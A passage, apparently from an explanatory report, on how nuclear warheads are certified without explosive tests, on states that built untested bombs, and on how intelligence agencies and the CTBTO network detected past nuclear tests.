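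The trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to measure closeness. The committee thought that a numerical measure was clearly needed, admitted that it could not supply one, and suggested that the laboratories might adapt existing statistics such as the Mahalanobis distance. This expresses how far a new item lies from the average of a group, in units of the group's own spread, and allows for features that tend to vary together. For two features it is

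d = √[(a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²)]

where a and b are the new item's distances from the average, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the features.

Suppose two features nearly always rose and fell together in the tested designs, with a correlation of 0.9. A new design one standard deviation above average on both features has a distance of about 1.0. A design one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has a distance of about 4.5, because hardly any tested design had that combination. An engineer who checked each feature separately would judge both new designs equally close to the tested ones.

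Distance from tested designs does not show whether a change is in a safe direction, however, and the committee insisted that a new design should move away from the cliffs where performance collapses. This is hard when there are several cliffs, because a change that gives the primary more margin to set off the second stage can reduce the margin of safety in an accident. New features can also introduce failure modes that the old designs never had. The committee therefore proposed checking any definition of "close enough" against past warhead anomalies and the repairs that followed, since a definition that would have accepted a known failure is of little use.

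The committee was also uneasy about the plan for certifying WR-1, which included only the bare minimum of experiments and assumed that they would go well. One surprise in a major hydrodynamic test could have caused a long delay. The committee suggested that the designers also build an experiment that should perform badly and check whether it did so in the way they predicted, which would test a code much more severely than another success. It also wanted the reviewers to include outsiders, such as retired designers and perhaps British experts, working with their own codes.

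By the time this advice appeared, the warhead was close to cancellation. A JASON review had persuaded Congress that the certification process had serious gaps, and in its spending law for fiscal year 2008 Congress ordered a research effort called Advanced Certification to address them. It gave NNSA no money for the replacement warhead, partly because many members wanted to see a nuclear strategy before paying for a new weapon. The Obama administration ended the warhead programme in 2009. No laboratory ever had to certify WR-1, so the committee's "in principle" conclusion was never tried in practice.

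### The warheads now in development

The idea behind the cancelled warhead has since returned under other names. Miller writes that the programme is just beginning to consider designs that match existing weapons in size, weight and yield but whose physical construction "could be considered 'new'". He says they fall within a well-tested "design space" and raise questions somewhere between those about an ageing part and those about an untried concept. He also warns that the skills needed for major modifications have atrophied.

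The two main programmes are the W87-1, for the Air Force's new Sentinel intercontinental missile, and the W93, for submarine-launched missiles. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the W87-1 in "Phase 6.3" and the W93 in "Phase 3". Both terms mean development engineering, but the government uses numbers beginning with 6 for changes to an existing weapon and plain numbers for new ones. The Navy's side of the W93 programme entered engineering and manufacturing development in 2026, according to Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026).

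| Programme | Status in the fiscal 2027 plans | Money requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W87-1 | Modification, in development engineering | $913 million, up from $649 million |
| W93 | New warhead, entering development engineering | $1.1 billion, up from $807 million |
| Air-delivered weapon, probably a bunker-buster | Concept | Part of a $100 million "futures program" |
| "WXX", linked to new re-entry systems | Concept | Probably part of the same $100 million |
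| Future sea-based strategic warhead | Early study | Probably part of the same $100 million |

The sums come from *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026). Liang had to identify the last two concepts by matching hints in the budget to studies already under way. In November 2026, a Senate committee's draft spending bill added $77 million for a bomb called the B94. *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades* (Trevithick, 2026) suggests that this might be the bunker-buster, but the committee gave no details.

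NNSA describes the W87-1 as a modification of the W87, a missile warhead that the laboratories tested before it entered service in the 1980s. But the pits will be new, and a different factory can make a slightly different object from the same drawing. David Hoagland, a senior NNSA official, told senators in 2025 that Los Alamos had produced the first new pit fit for the stockpile the previous October (Hoagland, in *Hoagland Opening Statement*). Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group that opposes Livermore's weapons work, fears that new pits could cause certification problems and so create pressure to test. The group has an interest in finding such problems, but the 2023 National Academies committee also listed manufacturing changes among the things that could invalidate a calibrated code.

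The W93 departs further from the present stockpile. NNSA says the warhead's key nuclear components will draw on designs already deployed or previously tested, and that it will not need a nuclear explosive test. This broadly matches the 2009 committee's criterion. But two components can each have a good test record without ever having been tested together, and a new combination of familiar features can be far from anything tested, as the Mahalanobis example shows. Outsiders do not know how the laboratories measure the W93's closeness to tested designs, or whether they have agreed on a measure.

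Not even an outline is available for the three concepts, and a weapon that must survive being driven into the ground may make unusual demands on its design. The administration evidently does not plan to settle such doubts with nuclear tests. Its fiscal 2027 budget request had no line for nuclear testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026).

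### France tested first, then stopped

France has already put new warheads into service this way, after ending its tests in a more orderly manner. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac broke a three-year moratorium and announced a final series of up to eight explosions in French Polynesia. France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996. Their purposes included finishing work on a submarine warhead, collecting data for simulation, and trying out a "robust" design, with enough margin to tolerate later changes, as the basis for future warheads. France then signed the test ban treaty, ratified it in 1998 and dismantled its test site.

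The American laboratories had no such chance to prepare, according to Thomas Scheber, a former Pentagon official. He said politicians stopped American testing so abruptly that the laboratories could not run any tests specifically to check the codes they would write over the next thirty years. His remarks appear in the symposium proceedings *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

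The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, built its Simulation programme from the same kinds of equipment the Americans use: supercomputers, a flash x-ray facility in Burgundy that it shares with Britain, and the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux, which began experiments in 2014. It used these tools to certify two warheads that France never exploded in their final form, an air-launched one that entered service in 2009 and a submarine-launched one that followed in the mid-2010s.

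The French case shows that a country can field new warheads, and have its armed forces accept them, without a full test of the finished design. Outsiders cannot confirm that the warheads would work, because France has not exploded one and its assessments are secret. The designers were also cautious in the way the 2009 committee wanted, testing the basic concept first and then staying close to it. France had set off 210 nuclear explosions by the time it stopped testing, so its experience is weak evidence about what states with no test record could do.

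### Schneider's objection and Miller's reply

Mark Schneider, the former Pentagon official whose case for resumed testing provoked Miller's paper, thinks the whole approach is unsound. "Virtually nothing is put into service without testing the finished product," he wrote, in a passage Miller quotes. He conceded that engineers do not test bridges and dams to destruction, but said they often test scale models that way and build the real thing much stronger than it needs to be. A ban on any nuclear yield also rules out working scale models of warheads.

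At the symposium, which the National Institute for Public Policy recorded, Schneider drew his evidence from the 1958–1961 testing moratorium. Four designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve, and a large fraction of the warheads for the Polaris submarine missile would have been duds. A third of the weapons fielded after 1958 needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Much of this comes from a 1987 report to Congress that Miller himself wrote with two Livermore colleagues.

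Miller does not disown the report, but he answers that many of the failures date from the early development of the modern stockpile, that they are extremely unlikely to recur in it, and that designers now use them to check their codes. Many of the old anomalies have explanations. On finished products, he repeats that test explosions alone never certified a warhead, and adds in a footnote that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time. The aircraft comparison helps him less than it seems to, because manufacturers then fly a new aircraft many more times to look for faults that the first flight did not reveal.

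He also acknowledges that he has changed his mind. In March 1992 he told Congress that it would be imprudent to commit the country to further limits on testing until the laboratories had found other ways to meet their responsibilities. He now believes they have. His change of view carries some weight because he was responsible for more than a dozen nuclear tests, although he also helped to build the alternative to testing.

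One of Miller's stories partly supports Schneider. In 1974 he joined a Livermore group that was designing part of a bomb called the B77, using new concepts that the existing design tools were not suited to. The design did not perform as expected. Miller took over, and within about four months the group had designed, built and successfully tested a replacement. He tells the story to show how quickly the weapons complex once worked, but it also shows competent designers going beyond what their tools could handle and finding out from a test.

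Scheber gave two more recent examples. One type of warhead still in the stockpile failed a nuclear test before 1992, and nobody has explained why. The laboratories changed the design and the servicing procedures, but the moratorium prevented them from confirming the repair. In another warhead, there were doubts about a moving part that could be used to select different outputs. The laboratories disabled the part and gave up the options it provided. Scheber has not seen the details of warhead reliability for some years, so the test failure may have an explanation by now. If not, the failure is a stronger argument for testing than anything from 1961, because the weapon is still deployed.

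Schneider's argument is stronger for redesigned warheads than for old ones. He quotes Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, who said in 2000 that putting redesigns into the stockpile without testing was "nonsense". Agnew had recently served on the 1999 panel that Miller cites as the last proper outside review. However, the W93 is supposed to have the added margin and the basis in tested designs that the 2009 committee asked for, and Schneider does not show that those conditions are inadequate. Miller cannot show publicly that the redesigned warheads meet them, because most of the evidence is classified.

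Another speaker at the symposium, Franklin Miller (a former White House and Pentagon official, not the Livermore director), recalled that in the 1990s he proposed allowing extremely small nuclear explosions, and that the British and French governments agreed. He said the laboratory directors were also in favour until Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary threatened their budgets. Miller lost that argument and this is only his recollection, but if it is accurate, the directors' support in 1995 for a complete ban, and so for relying on simulation, was not a purely technical judgement. He nevertheless accepts their successors' view that no test is necessary, and would rather spend the money on new delivery systems.

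### Who would learn more from new tests?

Hecker argues that new tests would let rivals catch up because the American test record is already so long. More than half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests conducted worldwide before 1997 were American, according to Physics Today's *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* notes that the United States also had better technology for collecting data, including fibre-optic cables. In the toy example, one more test point would help a country with three much more than a country with fifty, which has probably ruled out Model B already.

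China would probably gain the most from resumed testing, since it has conducted few tests and is rapidly enlarging its arsenal. CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?* suggests that China could use new explosions to develop lighter and more sophisticated missile warheads, which have thin margins and are therefore the hardest to certify by calculation. Hecker accepts that the United States could also benefit in important ways, but thinks it would lose more than it gained.

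In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2026) replies that America's rivals are already testing in secret, so U.S. restraint is not holding them back. He relies on State Department findings about Russia and on the department's February 2026 statement that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He argues that explosions of that size would let designers confirm that a primary works and even develop new weapons. Scheber adds that governments decide whether to test according to their own interests, not because another country has tested.

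American officials have disagreed about whether China and Russia have tested in secret. In October 2025 Admiral Richard Correll told Congress that neither country had conducted a nuclear explosive test. Days later Senator Tom Cotton said that the CIA believed both had. Even if Schneider is right about the tests, explosions in the hundreds of tons are, as he concedes, "not comparable in value to high-yield nuclear testing". A country that has to hide its explosions must keep them small. If the United States resumed testing openly, Russia and China would have much less reason to hide their tests, and could learn more by conducting larger ones.

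## Have countries built nuclear weapons without ever testing them?

The American and French laboratories stopped exploding warheads after 1,054 and 210 tests, respectively, and they still check their codes against the results. People call this designing nuclear weapons "without testing", but they also use the phrase for countries that have never tested and have no such results. Those countries' governments must rely on a bomb that none of their own people has seen explode. The United States relied on such a bomb once, in 1945. South Africa and Pakistan each did so for about a decade, and Israel probably still does.

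### The Hiroshima bomb

The simplest nuclear weapon is a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another to start a runaway chain reaction. An implosion bomb, the ancestor of the modern primary, uses explosives to squeeze its core evenly from all sides, which is much harder to get right. In July 1945, Los Alamos scientists exploded an implosion device in the New Mexico desert because they were unsure it would work. They did not test the gun-type bomb before an American aircraft dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August.

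Even the gun took more work than expected. In a 1995 article that drew on interviews with weapon designers (reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi quote one participant who had thought the laboratory could "just go to the military and buy a gun". No existing gun was both fast enough and light enough for a bomber, so the staff designed their own and fired it many times with harmless substitutes for the enriched uranium. They had barely enough enriched uranium for one bomb, and a test with it would have used up the weapon.

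The Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four tonnes and wasted nearly all its uranium. A crash on take-off might have set it off, so an officer finished loading the gun in flight. One success in one attempt is also very weak evidence of reliability, since the failure rate could still have been as high as 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The designers were confident because of the gun trials and the fairly simple physics. Later programmes had the advantage of knowing from Hiroshima that a gun-type bomb could work.

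### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa's Atomic Energy Board started with the idea of using nuclear explosives in mining. According to David Albright's 1994 history for the Institute for Science and International Security, a small team fired a scale model of a gun-type device in May 1974, and a full-size version in 1976 with natural uranium, which could not produce a nuclear explosion. That year crews also finished the first of two deep shafts for underground tests at Vastrap, a range in the Kalahari Desert.

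According to Barletta and Ellington's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1999), a Soviet satellite discovered South Africa's nuclear test site on 30 July 1977. A second satellite passed over it four more times within a week. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then wrote to President Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear power from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He also wrote to the British prime minister on 8 August. The Americans seem to have had similar pictures but had not shared them with the British, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

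American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report by 15 August, according to *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a newspaper story from the end of that month. Officials in Washington could not tell whether a test was imminent, but they did not want to wait to find out. The French foreign minister warned of "grave consequences", which implied that France might cancel the power reactors it had agreed to supply. South Africa abandoned the site before the end of August.

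The foreign governments were right about the site's purpose but wrong about how soon South Africa could set off an explosion, because it had not yet enriched enough uranium for a bomb. According to Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, the team was preparing a cold test, which is a trial of a complete weapon with a substitute for the material that would explode. Barletta and Ellington add that a real nuclear test was to follow in 1978. Stumpf had reason to play the episode down, and officials destroyed the last papers on nuclear policy in 1993, but Albright also finds his explanation plausible.

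South Africa had to give up its planned test but continued its weapons programme. American agencies had judged in 1977 that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it, and Richelson writes in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* that they were right. The UN Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo that November. Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, writes that the discovery of the test site removed most doubts about South Africa's intentions. He also thinks the country's growing isolation helped convince its government that it needed a nuclear deterrent.

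South Africa's Atomic Energy Board first loaded a device with enriched uranium in November 1979. To check the physics, it relied on calculation and a single laboratory experiment in which the uranium briefly sustained a chain reaction. Armscor, the state arms company, then took over and judged the device unfit for service because its engineers were not sure enough that it would explode when it should, or that it would not explode by accident. They spent years on practical problems, such as making the projectile travel at the same speed every time, and finished the first bomb that met their own standards in August 1987. When the programme ended, the country had six complete devices and parts of a seventh.

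South Africa never measured the yield of its bombs. The designers calculated it at between 10 and 18 kilotons and did not try to narrow the range. Armscor officials later asked Albright why yield would matter if the purpose was only to demonstrate a capability. Under a strategy approved in 1978, the government would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an attack threatened, it would tell the United States privately, and if no help came, it would announce the bomb or explode one underground. A bomb for that purpose needs less proof than one intended for battle. Members of the African National Congress doubted that the government's intentions were so limited.

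South Africa built its bombs without testing them, but the last step of its strategy depended on being able to test one, which required a usable shaft. Armscor returned to the Kalahari in the late 1980s (Stumpf says 1987, Barletta and Ellington 1988), put up a shed over one of the test shafts and found the shaft intact. Soldiers held target practice nearby as cover.

South Africa's cautious design made its bombs heavy and required more uranium. Each bomb weighed about a tonne, and by early estimates the seven would have used enough uranium for 14 implosion weapons. Armscor studied implosion, but Albright doubts that its engineers could have met their own standards with such a weapon without exploding one. They would also have needed a full-scale cold test, which Armscor rejected because of the contamination and the risk of detection. A closed building strong enough to contain the blast would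 have cost about $3.5 million, roughly half the programme's annual budget. In July 1993 Armscor filled the shafts with concrete while international inspectors watched.

### Pakistan and Israel

Pakistan carried out cold tests of implosion weapons. By Pakistani accounts, its scientists conducted about two dozen, the first in March 1983, fifteen years before the country's first nuclear explosion. These were hydrodynamic tests of a whole weapon, in which real explosives compressed a core that could not produce a nuclear explosion. They could show whether the core imploded evenly, but not how much nuclear energy the weapon would release.

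Foreign governments worked out that Pakistan was pursuing nuclear weapons before it had tested one. In June 1983 the US State Department wrote that it had unambiguous evidence of a weapons programme. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush stopped certifying to Congress that Pakistan had no bomb, which cut off most American aid. Pakistan admitted only to having the components for one.

Pakistan may have needed less proof than a country starting from nothing. American officials said China had given it the design of a warhead that had exploded successfully in a 1966 Chinese test. If so, the cold tests mainly checked whether Pakistan had built a proven design correctly. Even that took several years. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a US official who compared the design to a recipe, which doesn't guarantee that a beginner's first cake will turn out well.

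Pakistan exploded its first nuclear devices in May 1998, in response to Indian tests earlier that month. Their success suggests that cold tests had been an adequate check on a basic fission bomb, though Pakistan had probably changed its designs since 1983. Foreign seismologists estimated yields well below those Pakistan announced, so the cold tests may have predicted the bombs' power poorly, or Pakistan may have exaggerated the yields.

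Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi date its first one to about 1968, with a question mark. American intelligence concluded in 1974 that Israel had already made some. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs taken inside it. Israel may have tested a weapon once. An American satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979, and *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) examines whether Israel was responsible.

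Outsiders know too little about Israel's weapons to say what their designers gave up by not testing. France is widely reported to have helped, and if French scientists shared what they had learned from their own explosions, Israel was in much the same position as Pakistan. Without such help, small, light warheads would have been the hardest for Israel to trust. Israel also had a diplomatic reason not to test. Historians describe a 1969 understanding between Golda Meir and Richard Nixon that the United States would tolerate the programme as long as Israel neither tested nor declared a weapon. Other governments have believed in the Israeli arsenal for half a century without a demonstration, and deterrence depends mostly on that belief.

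### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore set out to learn how far newcomers could get with public information alone. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes the question, which described the newcomers as "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons". The name "Nth Country" came from a worry at the time about which country would be the next, or "Nth", to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving reports, but government censors removed most of the technical content.

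The first two participants, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The participants could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's facial expression might give something away.

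The team chose an implosion bomb. They could have finished a gun-type design much sooner, but they found implosion more interesting and thought it had more potential for later development. Two reviewers objected that this was a scientist's choice, and that a real government might care more about quick results.

The work took almost three years instead of the one the laboratory had expected, although the total effort was only about three person-years, according to the reports. The final design was detailed enough for a machine shop to build, and in April 1967 it went through a "hypothetical test". Dobson and Selden learned the result only after they had finished briefing officials around the country. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

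A small team could therefore design a basic fission weapon from public sources by 1967, at least on paper. But the team needed people with access to the results of hundreds of explosions to confirm that the design would work, and a real Nth country would have nobody to ask. Dobson and Selden themselves considered their bomb credible without a test, but they wrote that they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing".

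The experiment also left out nearly all the work of making a bomb, including producing plutonium, shaping explosives and assembling a device. The team estimated in its report that the plutonium plants would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year and several hundred staff to run them. The bomb would have fitted into an aircraft or a truck but not onto a missile. Frank placed the physicists in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

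### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that understanding was much harder to pass on. MacKenzie and Spinardi built a theory on the same idea, distinguishing explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* applies the same distinction to the question of where new nuclear states find their workers. People acquire tacit knowledge through practice, usually alongside someone who already has it. If weapon design depends on tacit knowledge, even an experienced country would have to reinvent part of the craft after a long enough break in practice.

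Their first evidence is that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years of the first staffing plans, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and much of the extra work was practical engineering.

Later programmes also had difficulty copying a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American implosion design, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to build their version and had to repeat most of the calculations and experiments. Britain needed five years, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

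The American designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed described their work as closer to an art than a science. They said a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several weaknesses in this evidence. Some designers wanted to prevent a test ban, so they had a motive to say that nobody could learn their craft without tests. The Soviet and British programmes had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, the first test of every foreign programme seemed to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if the skill passes only from person to person. (North Korea's first test, in 2006, was a disappointment.) Livermore's first two tests, in 1953,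 failed despite its access to the Los Alamos documents, but it had deliberately tried something new.

South Africa's experience suggests that weapon builders need practical experience but can get it without nuclear tests. In the early 1980s only about 20 people built the devices, and Albright found little evidence of significant Israeli help with the design. Most of the problems he reports were in manufacturing and reliability, and the engineers solved them by building and testing parts. Iraq, by contrast, had bought much of the equipment it needed by 1991, along with relevant computer programs, but still had no settled design. MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly blame a shortage of skilled people, although Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also set the programme back.

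The theory therefore applies least to simple, heavy bombs, as MacKenzie and Spinardi largely concede. They accept that these bombs tolerate more error and that judgement matters most for compact designs in which a small change can sharply reduce performance. The warheads in the modern American arsenal are compact designs of this kind.

### Designers who have never seen a test

In 1993, a year after the last American nuclear test, Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future. Several feared that designers would lose their judgement. One expected to see "far too many people who are willing to certify new or modified nuclear weapons" based on little or no data.

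Older designers had seen something similar during the 1958–1961 moratorium. One told MacKenzie and Spinardi that "you start[ed] to believe your calculations", and that young colleagues believed them even more once the veterans had left. When testing resumed, the laboratories learned from an explosion that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

Nearly everyone who now assesses American warheads must have learned much or all of the work without tests. A designer who had finished ten years of training by the last American test in 1992 must have started by about 1982, and would be around 70 today. Los Alamos set up an in-house school for new designers in the 1990s. New designers have since practised on archived test data, subcritical experiments, laser fusion and design studies such as the Reliable Replacement Warhead.

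Since testing ended, the laboratories have explained many old anomalies that designers had merely worked around, which counts against the strongest version of the theory. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Stewardship is partly an expensive effort to prevent that erosion.

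But explaining an old test exercises a different skill from deciding whether to trust a code on a new design. Miller, the former Livermore director who defends stewardship, says the skills for major modifications have atrophied. The W93 will give the new generation much more design practice. The engineers will be able to compare their predictions with experiments on parts of the warhead, but not with an explosion of the whole warhead.

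## How much warning have nuclear explosions given?

A country that builds a bomb without testing it gives other governments no explosion to detect. How much they lose depends on what they have learned from past explosions. Before a test, they may see work at the test site and realize that a test is coming. The explosion then confirms that the country has a working device, and the yield and debris can show what kind of device it is. Governments have often learned one of these things and missed the others.

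### How outsiders detect an explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network called the International Monitoring System. In February 2026 the network had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record air-pressure waves too low in frequency for people to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

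An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, and the shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side, are usually stronger. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes, but they cannot use this comparison to tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. For that they need radioactive debris, which the wind may take days or weeks to carry to a station. A well-sealed underground explosion may release no debris.

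Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, put the smallest explosion that the network can detect at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Seismologists convert between yield and magnitude with formulas that depend on the local rock. A common one for hard rock in a stable region is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. For 500 tonnes it gives a magnitude of about 4.2. The scale is logarithmic, so an error of only 0.2 in the magnitude nearly doubles or halves the estimated yield.

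Detection sensitivity varies by location. Around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, the CTBTO's list of seismic events is incomplete below a magnitude of about 4.0, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026). The recordings contain many smaller events, but the standard software misses them because it detects events by a sudden rise in the energy reaching a station, which a weak signal may not produce.

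Seismologists can find weaker signals in two main ways. One is to combine many sensors in an array, so that the random noise partly cancels out. In theory, sensitivity rises with the square root of the number of sensors, so an array of 16 is four times as sensitive as a single sensor. The other is to search the recordings for a wave pattern that matches an earlier event at the same place, which Kitov says lowers the detection threshold about tenfold. This matching works well at old test sites, where past explosions supply the pattern. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites two Livermore specialists who estimated that the network might detect explosions of a few tonnes or less at such sites.

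### The Soviet Union, 1949

The United States had its first detection network running routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. This was the network's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111, according to Burr (2009), who edits declassified documents at the National Security Archive. Further flights, some of them British, and rainwater that the US Navy had secretly collected in Alaska and Washington gave further evidence of the explosion. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

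The Soviet test surprised American analysts, who for several years had called mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, although they thought mid-1950 possible. The CIA's estimators were so cut off from the scientific work that they repeated the 1953 date three days before Truman announced the test, when the scientists had already analysed the debris. The director of the CIA then told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months".

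The physical evidence was much better than the forecast. Scientists worked out from the debris that the bomb had used plutonium, and they dated the explosion to within a few days. Analysts later found weak acoustic signals in their records, which helped them locate the explosion to within about 100 miles.

### China, 1964

Fifteen years later the United States could photograph China's preparations from above. By early August 1964, photographs of Lop Nur showed a 325-foot tower, with bunkers and instrument sites under construction around it. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, concluded that the site could be ready in about two months. But analysts expected the test to come after the end of the year, because the only Chinese reactor they had found could not have made enough plutonium before mid-1965. They recognised that preparing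 a site so far ahead of the bomb was odd, and attributed it to uneven progress in Chinese programmes.

China tested on 16 October, 51 days after the estimate. The warning was still of some use. The State Department announced on 29 September that a test was coming, to soften its effect on world opinion, according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014).

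The debris then showed why the analysts had the date wrong. China had used enriched uranium, not plutonium, so the reactor they had based their estimate on had nothing to do with the first bomb. Weeks later American officials still could not explain where the uranium had come from. In the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), analysts identified the device as an implosion bomb and thought it was large and heavy, but they could not estimate its size with confidence. They named a Chinese plant at Lanzhou as the most likely source of the uranium but could not quite rule out a foreign one, and the debris did not show how many more bombs China could make.

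### India, 1974 and 1998

India's first test, on 18 May 1974, surprised the United States partly because hardly anyone was looking for it. The Nixon administration had given the Indian programme a low priority, as Burr explains in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. An official inquiry by the Intelligence Community Staff, *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), followed within two months. It found no "sense of urgency" among the agencies, which had studied India's capabilities more than its intentions. Analysts may each have assumed that somebody else was responsible for finding firm evidence of those intentions, and the staff criticised them for not involving the centre that interpreted satellite photographs.

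The low yield of the 1974 explosion also gave outsiders some idea of the device's quality. In a secret 1996 assessment, American officials still called the test a "near failure", according to Jha's *'Smiling Buddha' was a near failure, claims US cable*. They gave no reason, but the National Security Archive, which obtained the document, thought they probably meant the low yield.

In late 1995 American agencies detected preparations for a test at India's Pokhran site. US diplomats confronted the Indian government, which put off the test. But Indian officials learned from the confrontation what American satellites could detect, and they hid later preparations more carefully. American agencies gave no warning before India exploded several devices on 11 May 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* records wide agreement in Washington that this failure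 was "a major lapse", although specialists had known since 1974 that India could test at any time. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* calls the official explanations for the failures of 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar".

India's announcements also showed a limit of seismic detection. Two days after the first explosions, India announced two more, both well under a kiloton, and foreign seismologists found no sign of them.

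### The flash of 1979 and North Korea's tests

A nuclear explosion in the open air flashes twice, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then becomes transparent. The United States built its Vela satellites to look for this double flash. One recorded a very similar signal over the South Atlantic on 22 September 1979, but aircraft sent to collect debris found no conclusive evidence. A panel of scientists appointed by the White House concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion and that a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite. Several government scientists and intelligence analysts disagreed. South Africa was an early suspect, but it did not load its first device until that November, and attention has since turned mainly to Israel. Without conclusive debris, outsiders still disagree about whether there was an explosion.

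North Korea's first test left much less doubt. The government announced on 3 October 2006 that it would test, and did so six days later. Seismic stations recorded the explosion immediately, and within about a week the United States confirmed from radioactive debris in the air that it had been nuclear. North Korea had reportedly told China to expect about four kilotons. The CTBTO measured a magnitude of 4.1, which the formula converts to about a third of a kiloton, so foreign governments could see that the device had performed badly.

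The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to Floyd. It measured the last, in September 2017, at magnitude 6.1, which the formula converts to a yield of roughly 160 kilotons. North Korea said it had exploded a hydrogen bomb, and the yield made that plausible but didn't prove it. Debris is less reliable evidence for underground tests. No outside laboratory reported finding radioactive gas from the 2009 explosion, for example.

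### How late the signal came

Every country discussed here had been working on a bomb for years before its first explosion. China's leaders had made their main decisions by April 1956, more than eight years before their test. In each case foreign intelligence agencies knew about the programme before the explosion, or at least about the nuclear industry that made a bomb possible. The explosion added proof, a date and some knowledge of the design. Test preparations gave only weeks of notice for China's first test, and none for the Soviet Union's or India's.

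South Africa is the main exception, because satellites found its test site early enough for foreign governments to stop the test. Pakistan's first explosion came far too late to serve as a warning, because American officials had already been sure of its weapons programme for fifteen years.

A first test usually came before a large arsenal. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. In early 1965 American analysts counted only two Chinese jet bombers able to carry a bomb like the one China had tested. If a country tested as soon as it could, a government that detected its first test therefore had perhaps two to four years before it faced a substantial force.

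Repeated tests also let outsiders follow a programme's progress. In 1965 American analysts thought China was unlikely to have a deliverable hydrogen bomb for several years, but in June 1967 a Chinese aircraft dropped one in a test. North Korea's yields grew several hundredfold in eleven years, and outsiders could measure the growth with seismometers. Outsiders can learn of an untested arsenal from spies, defectors and photographs of factories, but those sources seldom show how well the weapons would work.

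### Why a muffled explosion is hard to detect

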